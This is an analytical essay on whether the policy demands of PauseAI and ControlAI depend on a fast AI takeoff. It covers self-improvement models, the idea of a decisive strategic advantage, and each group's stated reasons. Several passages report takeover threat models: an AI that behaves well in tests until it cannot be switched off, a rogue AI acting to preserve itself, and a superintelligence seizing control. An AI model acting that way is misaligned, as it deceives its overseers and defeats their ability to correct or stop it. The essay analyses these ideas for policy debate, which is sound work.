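# Do the PauseAI and ControlAI proposals depend on a fast AI takeoff?

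## PauseAI, ControlAI and the idea of a sudden AI takeover

PauseAI and ControlAI are campaign groups that want governments to stop companies from building AI systems too powerful for people to control. PauseAI calls for a global pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would keep anyone from building such AI for 20 years.

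PauseAI and ControlAI both warn that AI could cause human extinction. In the best-known account of how this could happen, an AI system gets good enough at AI research to improve itself, becomes far more capable than its makers within days or weeks, and then overpowers everyone. Many people who worry about AI find this account hard to believe. Whether they still have reason to support the campaigns depends on how much each demand assumes it.

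### The open letter and the two campaigns

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, before PauseAI and ControlAI were founded. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and AI research in general could continue.

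The reasons in the letter were propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "eventually" replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. The letter doesn't mention self-improvement or a single system taking over the world. The closest it comes to describing a sudden change is a remark about unpredictable models with "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear in training without anyone having planned them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) added discrimination, weaponisation and the concentration of economic power, and conceded that the necessary rules would take far longer than six months. The drafters may well have had a fast takeover in mind too, but they didn't include it in their public case.

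The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no major lab paused. A year later, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race" (*The Pause Letter*, 2024).

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, the first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers have since gathered outside the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's London office, and in May 2024 they held protests in thirteen countries. National chapters run their own campaigns. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the British chapter's minimum costs at £100,000 a year and credits the chapter with an open letter that 63 politicians signed.

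Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces PauseAI's name to the 2023 letter and reports that the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest funder. PauseAI rules out violence and law-breaking. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown out the two activists who later founded Stop AI, because they wanted civil disobedience.

ControlAI does more of its work directly with lawmakers. Andrea Miotti founded it in 2023 and is its chief executive. ControlAI's *About Us* page lists draft bills for the UK and the US among its products, along with videos, events and media work. Its staff explain the risk of superintelligence to lawmakers, most of whom, the group says, have never heard of it. ControlAI (2026) counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026. Its web page *Superintelligent AI* now puts the total at more than 400 in four countries,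 and says more than 125 UK lawmakers support the campaign. These are ControlAI's own counts, and the number of briefings measures effort better than influence. The group does have prominent allies. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, names Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as the leader of its campaign in Westminster. Members of the public take part by writing to their representatives. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and more than 10,000 emails sent by the UK subscribers.

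### From self-improvement to a fast takeoff

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

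The loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. A thousand copies of a model working on its successor would be enough, and no single program would have to rewrite its own code.

Good's argument has a gap where the speed should be. Each new machine could take a week to design, or ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to fill the gap in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a simple equation, which the researcher Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book:

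rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. From then on, as the system gets smarter, it puts more effort into improving itself, which makes it smarter still.

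How fast the loop runs depends on recalcitrance, or how hard further improvements are to make. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, $I$, and recalcitrance grows as $I^a$, the equation becomes $dI/dt = kI^{1-a}$, where $k$ is a constant. If $a = 0$, improvements never get harder, and intelligence grows exponentially with a doubling time of $\ln 2/k$. If $a = 1$, improvements get harder as fast as intelligence grows, so intelligence rises in a straight line. Growth is faster than exponential only if $a$ is below zero, meaning that improvements get easier. Even then, the starting pace depends on $k$, which can't be inferred from the existence of the loop.

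Grace gives an everyday example of a self-improvement loop too small for anyone to notice. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom expected that AI around human level would become no harder to improve, and perhaps easier, while the effort put into improving it would rise steeply. He therefore thought a fast transition more likely than a slow one. Grace reconstructed the argument in ten steps and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the claim that AI research shortly before crossover, the point at which an AI system mainly drives its own improvement, would either grow explosively by itself or be close to crossover.

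Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. The line between fast and moderate doesn't suit parliaments or treaty conferences, which could do little more in three months than in three days. It makes more sense to call a takeoff fast if AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in days to months, which is too short for institutions to respond. The first premise of the account of a sudden takeover is that recursive self-improvement will lead to such a takeoff.

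### One winner

The second premise is that somebody, or some AI system, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom describes as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*).

That standard is hard to meet. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have met it just after the Second World War, when no other country had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

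ControlAI's definition of superintelligence implicitly includes part of this premise. On its website, ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Bostrom's definition requires only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Anyone who accepts ControlAI's wording has already granted that the system is more powerful than each country individually, but not that it could beat a coalition of countries or another system of the same kind.

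Speed makes dominance more likely because it turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every $D$ months and the nearest rival is $L$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^{L/D}$. For a six-month lead, that factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

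Still, either premise can be true without the other. If doubling still takes a month but the rival is only a week behind, the leader is ahead by less than 20%. Rivals could stay that close by hiring each other's staff, reading each other's papers or stealing each other's models. Grace also pointed out that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. Even Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the idea of an intelligence explosion, discusses "local versus distributed" explosions in a separate section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

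Dominance could also come slowly. Forethought, a research group, asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. To illustrate with invented numbers, a country that starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows at 10% a year, while the rest grows at 3%, would have nine tenths of the total after about 50 years. That would give other countries a long time to respond, and Forethought sets aside the possibility that they would intervene by force.

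Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defended a quicker version, in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so that a century of change happens in one to ten years. He argued against the view that other projects would always be only slightly weaker than the leader and that coalitions would form against it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that a few months later he realised one of his key arguments had an important flaw. A slow takeoff could therefore still lead to dominance, but the case for this is much weaker than the case that starts from a fast takeoff.

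### What is left without the two premises

Someone can reject both premises and still think that AI could speed up AI research by a lot, so long as the result is not a leap within months, and that superintelligence could arrive soon. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual but which nobody would want to ski down. Four years is enough time to pass a law, but it may not be enough to negotiate a treaty and build the inspectorate to enforce it.

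The AI could also be misaligned, meaning that it does not act according to the values of the people it is supposed to serve. Burden describes an argument by the researcher Stephen Omohundro that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and to protect itself, because it cannot achieve the goal if it no longer exists. This argument applies to a capable system however long it took to become capable. But slower development gives people more chance to see weaker systems go wrong first, and to correct or replace them.

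Companies and governments could lose control of AI gradually, without a sudden takeover. If they hand over one task after another to systems they cannot check, and come to depend on those systems, they could end up unable to correct, stop or replace them.

People can also misuse AI that stays under human control. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a drug-discovery model that, as researchers showed in 2022, could produce designs for new biochemical weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought's essay, adds the example of autocracies that rely on AI to stay in power. The essay treats very rapid progress as likely, but a government does not need superintelligence, or an advantage over the whole world, to oppress its own citizens. AI that does as its owners wish could also put a great many people out of work.

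### A test for each demand

Because so much danger remains without a sudden takeover, a demand may have enough support without that account. Checking this starts with the reasons the campaign itself gives. The campaign may state one of the account's premises outright. It may also need a premise it doesn't state, which can be tested by supposing the premise is false and asking what the measure would then achieve. Or the premise may add only urgency, in which case the measure would make sense anyway, and the fear of a fast takeoff explains why the campaign wants it this year.

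Each demand then receives one of three verdicts. It is dependent if it fails without the two premises, weakened if it survives with less force or a smaller scope, and independent if it stands unchanged. The prominence of a premise in a campaign does not decide the verdict, because the campaign may have a second reason that is sufficient by itself. Many measures are defended for mixed reasons. PauseAI (2024), for example, defends a ban on training with copyrighted material on grounds of copyright and inequality, as well as slower progress towards superintelligence. An independent demand can still be unwise, for instance because it is too expensive or impossible to enforce.

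A hypothetical harbour town faces storm surges, which arrive within hours, and a sea that will rise by half a metre over a century. The council has several plans, and then new research convinces everybody that the surges will never come. A ban on new houses on the lowest land is independent of the surges, because the rising sea would reach those houses anyway. The case for a four-metre sea wall is weakened, because the town now needs only a lower wall and can build it in stages rather than by next winter. A floodgate across the harbour mouth is dependent on the surges. Engineers designed it to close for a few hours at a time so that ships could pass the rest of the week, so it is no use against water that stays high permanently. Without storms there is no reason to build the gate, even if the council's leaflet about it mentioned only "flooding".

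## The reasons PauseAI gives for each demand

PauseAI publishes its demands in a short policy proposal and argues for them on separate web pages about extinction, AI takeover and the ways a pause could go wrong. In the proposal's 9 October 2024 version, PauseAI attached numbers to several demands. Some are counts of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts, and others are counts of FLOP, the arithmetic operations that training takes.

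| Demand in October 2024 | PauseAI's stated reason |
|---|---|
| A treaty signed by all UN member states | Countries and companies won't give up a competitive advantage for long unless the others pause too |
| An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve deployments and any training run above a certain size, "e.g. 1 billion parameters" | No separate reason; the agency would carry out the treaty |
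| No training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 (over 10^12 parameters, over 10^25 FLOP, or expected to be more capable) unless its safety can be guaranteed | Nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and the problem may have no solution |
| No deployment until tests show that a model has no dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities may change as AI improves, so independent testers must look for them |
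| Strong democratic control, even over safe AI | Superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control |
| A ban on training with copyrighted material | Copyright, inequality and slower progress towards superintelligence |
| Liability of developers for crimes committed with their AI | Developers would have more incentive to make models safe |
| Limits on publishing more efficient algorithms | A new algorithm could cause "a sudden capability jump" |
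| Limits on progress in computer hardware | People might one day train a superintelligence on consumer hardware |

A developer would need the agency's approval for a model with more than a billion parameters, and would need to guarantee safety for one with more than a trillion. PauseAI gives the lower figure only as an example, but it would cover a huge number of models. Even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters.

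A model comes under the stricter rule if it meets any one of the three tests. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the test of expected capability is meant to catch smaller models that are still dangerous. It acknowledges that this test is tricky to enforce because a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training.

The rule requires safety to be "guaranteed", and nobody can guarantee that for a large general model today, so it amounts to a ban for now. PauseAI is inconsistent about what would end the ban. In one passage of the same page, it says governments should wait for "a good enough consensus" that developers can build aligned AI of any strength, and in another, it says they should wait until provably safe AI is possible. Researchers might reach a consensus after some years of encouraging experiments, but they may never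 find a proof about the behaviour of a large neural network. PauseAI accepts that possibility, and says governments should then never allow anyone to train such systems. It does want the agency to approve some larger training runs in the meantime, because safety researchers need to learn from bigger systems.

### Why PauseAI wants to stop large training runs

PauseAI's main reason for the limit on training is that a superintelligence could take control of the world. PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* gives the argument in five steps. A superintelligence that pursues its own goals is likely to exist in the near future. Some copy of it will try to take over, either because someone tells it to or because control would help it reach another goal. The attempt is likely to succeed. The takeover would be permanent, and probably bad for most people.

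Self-improvement plays only a small part in this argument. PauseAI expects superintelligence to come from new training methods, better software around the models, and larger scale, all of which human engineers already work on. It mentions self-improvement later, as the sixth of seven advantages an AI would have over people. The others are speed, energy supply, the ability to run many copies, memory, collaboration between copies, and freedom from the limits of a human body. PauseAI also allows that the takeover itself could be gradual and last months.

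The argument depends much more on decisive strategic advantage. PauseAI reasons that an AI in control of the world could prevent any other AI from taking over, so a takeover could happen only once, and the first system capable of it would probably try. But nearly all of the seven advantages are over people without AI help. If several companies have systems of similar strength, an AI that tries to take over also has to beat the other systems and the people who use them. PauseAI comes close to this objection when it mentions that an aligned superintelligence might be able to stop the rest, but it doesn't discuss a world with many comparable systems.

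PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* puts more weight on misalignment. People have destroyed other animals' habitats without hating the animals, because they wanted the land, and PauseAI fears that an AI with slightly wrong goals would treat people the same way. PauseAI also argues from selection that, as developers keep trying new models and instructions, one version will eventually act to preserve itself, and "a single rogue AI is all it takes". This last claim again assumes that one system could overpower everybody. If it couldn't, a rogue AI might still do great damage, but people and other AI systems could fight back.

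The same page opens with a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes from superintelligence at 14% on average. PauseAI's *FAQ* also gives the median, 5%. The average is higher because a minority of researchers gave much higher estimates. PauseAI compares the 14% to the chance that a new plane will crash on its test flight. The comparison also works at 5%, since few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

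PauseAI wants governments to pause now because nobody knows which model will be the first to threaten humanity's existence. It does not think that current models do, and it expects that most of the next ones won't either. But superintelligence might take months or decades, and PauseAI wants governments to act as if they had very little time. It borrows this rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest one possible. An early pause would also leave a margin for imperfect enforcement and unexpected advances in algorithms.

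This reason assumes only that the danger may be near, which is a weaker assumption than a fast takeoff. Someone could expect AI to take five years to go from human-level to far superhuman and still be unsure whether those five years will start next spring. Russell's rule is weak because it ignores the downsides of a pause. Applied strictly, it would have justified a pause in 2015. PauseAI concedes that governments have to weigh the risk against the benefits they would give up, but judges that the risk is already large enough to justify a pause.

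PauseAI wants control over training as well as deployment because it doesn't trust tests to find every danger. It asks for common standards and independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but warns against relying on such tests alone. Its page on extinction suggests one reason, which is that an AI that knows people can switch it off might behave well until it is sure they no longer can, so a test before deployment would find nothing wrong.

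PauseAI gives a separate reason for democratic control. It argues that even if researchers solved alignment and a superintelligence did exactly what its operator wanted, the operator could use it to invent new weapons, hack every computer and overthrow governments. PauseAI still assumes that the operator would have a very large advantage over everyone else.

### Why the pause has to be international

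PauseAI wants a treaty because of the incentives each country faces. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* describes a race to the bottom, in which a country that speeds up keeps most of the benefit while the whole world shares the harm from poor safety.

Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that races gains 5 but does 2 damage to every country, including itself. A country that races is always 3 better off than if it had held back, whatever the other nine do. When all ten race, each gains 5 and suffers 20 damage, so each ends up 15 worse off than if nobody had raced. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever a country's gain from racing is larger than the damage it does to itself and smaller than the damage it does to all countries combined. The damage could come from a superintelligence or from engineered viruses, and it could build up slowly.

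PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough to enforce a treaty against countries that break it, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. It lists ten ways to catch violators, including satellite images, rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, and inspections of data centres and chip factories. Most of these rely on large training runs needing a lot of specialised equipment. By PauseAI's figures, GPT-4 took 25,000 Nvidia chips at $10,000 each. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller plan for limiting access to this equipment, called a "Compute Pause Button", which PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, worked on with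 outside researchers.

PauseAI has changed its position, or at least its emphasis, on whether one country should pause first. In October 2024 it wrote that individual countries "can and should" pause immediately, the United States above all, but that nobody could expect a country to pause alone for long. Its present leaders take a firmer line. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, describes the demand as a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". The change protects the group against the complaint that the West would pause while China carried on.

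In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI also no longer asked for every UN member to sign the treaty. It wrote that the United States and China had to take part, that no single country should be able to veto the treaty, and that the usual process takes years, which "we may not have". It also wanted all countries to support the treaty, but did not explain how to get that support without letting any of them block the result. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if a country refused, the others could go ahead without it but would have to rely on pressure to stop it from training AI.

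By April 2026 the agency was called the AI Safety Agency, and PauseAI had added a veto at the later stage of deployment. A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe. The coalition could also object to the instructions the system receives or the values its developers give it. The veto provides a procedure for the democratic control that PauseAI demands, at least among governments. It would also let a group of autocracies block a system because its values were too liberal.

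### Algorithms and chips

PauseAI's proposal lists the limits on algorithms and hardware under long-term policy. They are meant to address a weakness in the rest of the plan. Inspectors can find a training run that needs thousands of chips in one building, but they couldn't find one that fits on a home computer. PauseAI expects the cost of training to keep falling until a potentially superintelligent model costs a few thousand dollars or less.

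PauseAI's figures suggest that better hardware alone would take a little over 40 years to cut the cost of GPT-4's computing power from about $250 million to $2,500. This assumes that the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, the rate PauseAI gives for 2006 to 2021. If better algorithms also halved the necessary computation every year, it would take only about 12 years. The rate for algorithms is an assumption for illustration, and a superintelligence might need far more computation than GPT-4. But the shorter time shows why PauseAI wants to restrict work on algorithms as well as hardware.

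PauseAI's main example of a jump in AI is the Transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that PauseAI says "enabled virtually all recent progress in AI". It warns that another such jump could come at any time. It is also concerned about methods that improve a model after training, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers, and about methods that spread one training run over many locations, which would make it hard for inspectors to find.

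The "sudden capability jump" that PauseAI describes is more ordinary than a fast takeoff. People invent an algorithm and publish it, and other developers use it, so no AI has to improve itself. The jump could also be modest by the standards of a takeoff, since getting from the Transformer to GPT-4 took several years and a lot of hardware. PauseAI needs to assume that one publication could make the treaty's limits on computation too loose before governments had time to tighten them.

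In October 2024, PauseAI cited the ban on illegal pornography as a precedent for banning information. By April 2026 it was citing biosecurity, where it argues that limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. The newer comparison is closer because virus research, like research on algorithms, has legitimate uses. But every AI company profits from a more efficient algorithm, while hardly anyone makes money from a deadlier virus. PauseAI acknowledges that software is harder to control than hardware because it is so easy to copy.

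PauseAI mentions a fast takeoff in its case for limiting hardware. It quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who warned that better chips would pile up if a pause covered only training. If their performance doubled every two and a half years, AI systems would get 16 times faster in ten years and 256 times faster in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of that improvement immediately, and AI might advance suddenly. This is called a hardware overhang. In Belrose's warning, the pause itself causes the takeoff, without recursive self-improvement. PauseAI replies that there are strong arguments against an overhang, but it supports limits on hardware anyway. It adds that nobody should lift the pause until they know how to build safe AI on both old and new chips.

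PauseAI lists the copyright ban and developer liability under "other measures that effectively slow down" AI. It gives three reasons for the copyright ban. One is slower progress, and the other two are unrelated to superintelligence. Its stated reason for liability is that developers would take more care. The heading suggests that PauseAI also welcomes the delay, and it may value both measures for this side effect, which other supporters of copyright or liability law would see as a drawback.

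### A fixed line and a moving frontier

In October 2024 PauseAI's opening demand was a pause on training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". In February 2025 PauseAI changed this to a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems", and it still summarised its proposal in those words in 2026. But it kept the sentence about never allowing such systems if the alignment problem can't be solved, so the pause is temporary only if alignment research succeeds.

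The limits themselves hardly changed. PauseAI kept the limits of 10^12 parameters and 10^25 FLOP, and replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4.

When OpenAI trained GPT-4, the 10^25 FLOP line was close to the most compute that anyone had used. Developers can now reach it much faster. The 25,000 chips used for GPT-4 could each do at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At a third of that speed, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 45 days. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the next generation of chips, also running at a third of its maximum speed, would take three and a half days.

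A treaty with this threshold would therefore stop not only the next leap in capability but, today, almost all new general models from the leading companies, including many that are weaker than models already on sale. A company could not train a cheaper model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP unless it could guarantee the model's safety, while the limit on training would not apply to its competitors' much stronger models trained before the treaty. The agency might still refuse to approve those models for use, but the proposal leaves open whether models already in use would need approval. PauseAI's FAQ says that almost all existing AI would stay legal, which suggests that PauseAI does not want to remove many of them.

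PauseAI's wording and its compute limit now imply different policies. The phrase "the most powerful general AI systems" refers to newer models every few months, while the limit of 10^25 FLOP stays at GPT-4's level. Halting AI at its present level would require a much higher limit. Someone who thinks the world had already gone too far by 2024 might keep the current one, but would then need a rule for the models that companies have trained since.

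### PauseAI's objection to a single AI project

Some people who want to slow AI down would let one international organisation continue the most advanced work while everyone else stops. PauseAI mentions one such plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), and says it is not a PauseAI proposal. PauseAI grants that a central project would make AI development easier to control, but objects that it "creates a single point of failure".

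PauseAI objects that centralisation might make takeover risks worse, but doesn't develop the point. It presumably means that if the single project built a misaligned system, or the wrong people took control of it, no rival would have a comparable system with which to resist. The agency PauseAI proposes would approve and inspect other people's work, and the proposal doesn't give it a laboratory for building advanced AI.

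Not everyone near PauseAI rules out a central research body. In an essay about the world after a pause, Elmore leaves the question open and offers CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together, as a possible model. She also asks whether AI might have to stay below a certain limit forever. PauseAI's reading list, *Learn Why AI Safety Matters*, recommends ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* for its detailed plan, but this doesn't commit PauseAI to every part of that plan.

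### What PauseAI tells the public

At protests, PauseAI makes a simpler case. In one flyer, it says that experts have given a dire warning and nobody has a serious plan for controlling AI, so it wants a worldwide pause on the race to superintelligence. Its protest demands have become more specific over time. In May 2023 the group wanted a summit. In December 2025 it gathered in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence. In February 2026 it called on the EU to start negotiations for a global treaty.

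In September 2026, PauseAI held one of the first protests of its kind in Germany. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* profiles Benjamin Schmidt, a PauseAI campaigner who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. Schmidt compares AI to the broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which an apprentice brings to life and can't stop. Ten or twelve years ago he thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away, but ChatGPT and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, convinced him that it was close. Neither his belief that superintelligence is close nor his worry that people may not be able to control it requires AI to improve itself within days.

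PauseAI's leaders have also begun to warn about slower dangers. Da Rui and Fournes criticise AI companies for worrying too little about the concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. They think gradual disempowerment has already begun and could lock in a bad future.

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. To keep the message consistent, the central organisation gives local groups guidelines and approved training material, and it can withdraw their right to use the PauseAI name. The texts are therefore good evidence of the reasons PauseAI has chosen to give in public, but much weaker evidence of what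 its members believe. Members can have quite different reasons for joining. The separate group PauseAI US, for example, includes artists who object to the use of their work and actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, and a slow takeoff would not reassure either group. PauseAI doesn't say whether it would drop any demand if a fast takeoff turned out to be impossible.

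## The reasons ControlAI gives in its 2024 plan

Unlike PauseAI, ControlAI made a ban on self-improving AI one of its main demands. *A Narrow Path*, the plan it published in October 2024, proposes that governments forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, defended the ban by warning of an intelligence explosion, but ControlAI gave other reasons for most of the plan.

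ControlAI started from the risk of human extinction and asked what response would deal with it for at least 20 years. The response also had to leave the world stable, with countries agreeing on the rules so that none had to force them on the rest.

Miotti explained the reasoning that month in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti described superintelligence as AI smarter than people across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all people combined. ControlAI expected it within three to 15 years. The lower figure came from a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the upper one allowed for diminishing returns from larger models. Miotti put little weight on the exact date, arguing that governments are so slow that even ten years would be a tight deadline, and that nobody knows how to control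 such a system. This reasoning works at any speed of takeoff, as long as companies reach superintelligence before anyone learns to control it.

The podcast's host objected that ChatGPT already seems helpful and well behaved. Developers get that behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Miotti compared this to giving an animal candy when it does something nice and hitting it with a stick when it doesn't, which still leaves the owner not knowing what goes on inside the animal or what it will do somewhere new. He added that even if one company solved the problem, another could deploy an uncontrolled system.

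That last point assumes that a rogue AI could gain something close to a decisive strategic advantage. If people with well-controlled AI could contain a rival's rogue system, a careless company would be dangerous but would not doom everyone.

### Three phases and twenty years

ControlAI divided the plan into three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The measures are four prohibitions, a licensing system and a treaty. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions would protect those laws from rivalry between countries and from rogue developers. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would lay the foundations for "transformative AI", which could do much of the work people do now but would remain a tool under human control.

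Miotti called the 20 years a "forcing function". Having a number in the plan made it possible to check whether all the measures together would hold for that long. A plan that only promised to reduce risk could never fail such a check. Miotti chose 20 because new institutions and new sciences take a long time to build, and people usually underestimate how long. Some people he knows think 20 years is too short. The figure is therefore an estimate of how slowly governments and scientists work, and it doesn't depend on the pace of a takeoff.

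ControlAI would let other AI development continue during those years. Miotti expected AI to automate the vast majority of labour at current rates even without superintelligence, and to transform education and work within five to ten years. Allowing this development makes the plan less drastic than its opponents might fear, but also harder to enforce, because an AI that can do most jobs is close to the AI that ControlAI wants to ban.

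Phase 2 is meant to solve this problem by giving people a way to measure intelligence. Miotti compared this to measuring temperature, which scientists first did by putting one hand in hot water and the other in cold. AI developers can't predict when a model will learn to code as well as a professional or to manipulate people. Their scaling laws only describe an observed pattern in how models improve with more data and computing power. With a science of intelligence, governments could find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable and stop a safe distance below it.

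Miotti also hopes that developers will be able to specify what an AI must never do and prove mathematically that it won't. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, at great expense. Miotti would at first accept proofs of a few core components, under stated assumptions such as no internet access.

The host doubted that the science would come first, because people built steam engines before they had a theory of them and learned from the engines that failed. Miotti answered that humanity can learn from an exploding factory or a plane crash because most people survive it, but that there would be few or no second attempts with superintelligence. His answer is convincing if humanity is unlikely to survive the first serious failure. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, developers will see smaller failures first, and the steam engine is a better guide than Miotti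 allows.

### The four prohibitions

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists the prohibitions and turns the plan into powers for a national regulator. The prohibitions would apply to AI of any size, including models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

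The first prohibition is on superintelligent AI, which the brief defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. ControlAI's reason is the risk of extinction. It is hard to tell when a model is getting close to superintelligence. Computing power is the best available proxy, but Miotti admitted that it is imperfect. Developers had recently got much better models from the same amount of computation by changing the balance between model size and data. OpenAI's o1 model, released a month before the podcast, got better answers by computing for longer after a user asked a question, and a limit on training doesn't capture that extra computation.

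Miotti therefore proposed a second test, which would catch small but unusually capable models. Governments would give AI systems the same tasks as remote workers, and a system that did better than the workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold.

Miotti draws the line at human level because of I. J. Good's argument that since people can develop AI, an AI as competent as a person could do it too, and much faster. Miotti expected "a very quick" acceleration to follow. Someone who doesn't expect that acceleration could still want to ban superintelligence, but would have less reason to draw the line so far below superintelligence.

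The second prohibition covers what ControlAI calls unbounded AI. A system is unbounded if its developer can't provide a safety case (a robust argument that the system won't use certain dangerous capabilities). AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes a year after release, whereas engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it.

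Some AI systems would pass easily. A developer that trains a network only on pictures of cancer and gives it no way to run code can be confident that the network won't hack anything. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein structures but can't do much else. Miotti thought developers could bound general systems too, though nobody had yet done so. For example, a developer might show that its model had seen no chemical data and had not worked out any chemistry from the rest of its training.

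ControlAI's reason for this prohibition covers misuse as well as loss of control. Miotti named two dangerous capabilities, helping with biological weapons and with classified information about nuclear weapons, and a terrorist could use either even if the AI had no goals of its own. The rule could also be the broadest of the four, depending on when the developer has to provide the safety case. In the podcast, Miotti asked for it before deployment, but the brief would forbid even developing a system without one. A safety case written before training has to rely on a prediction of what the model will be able to do, and Miotti complains that nobody can make such predictions. Under the brief's wording, the regulator might therefore have to stop nearly all new general models.

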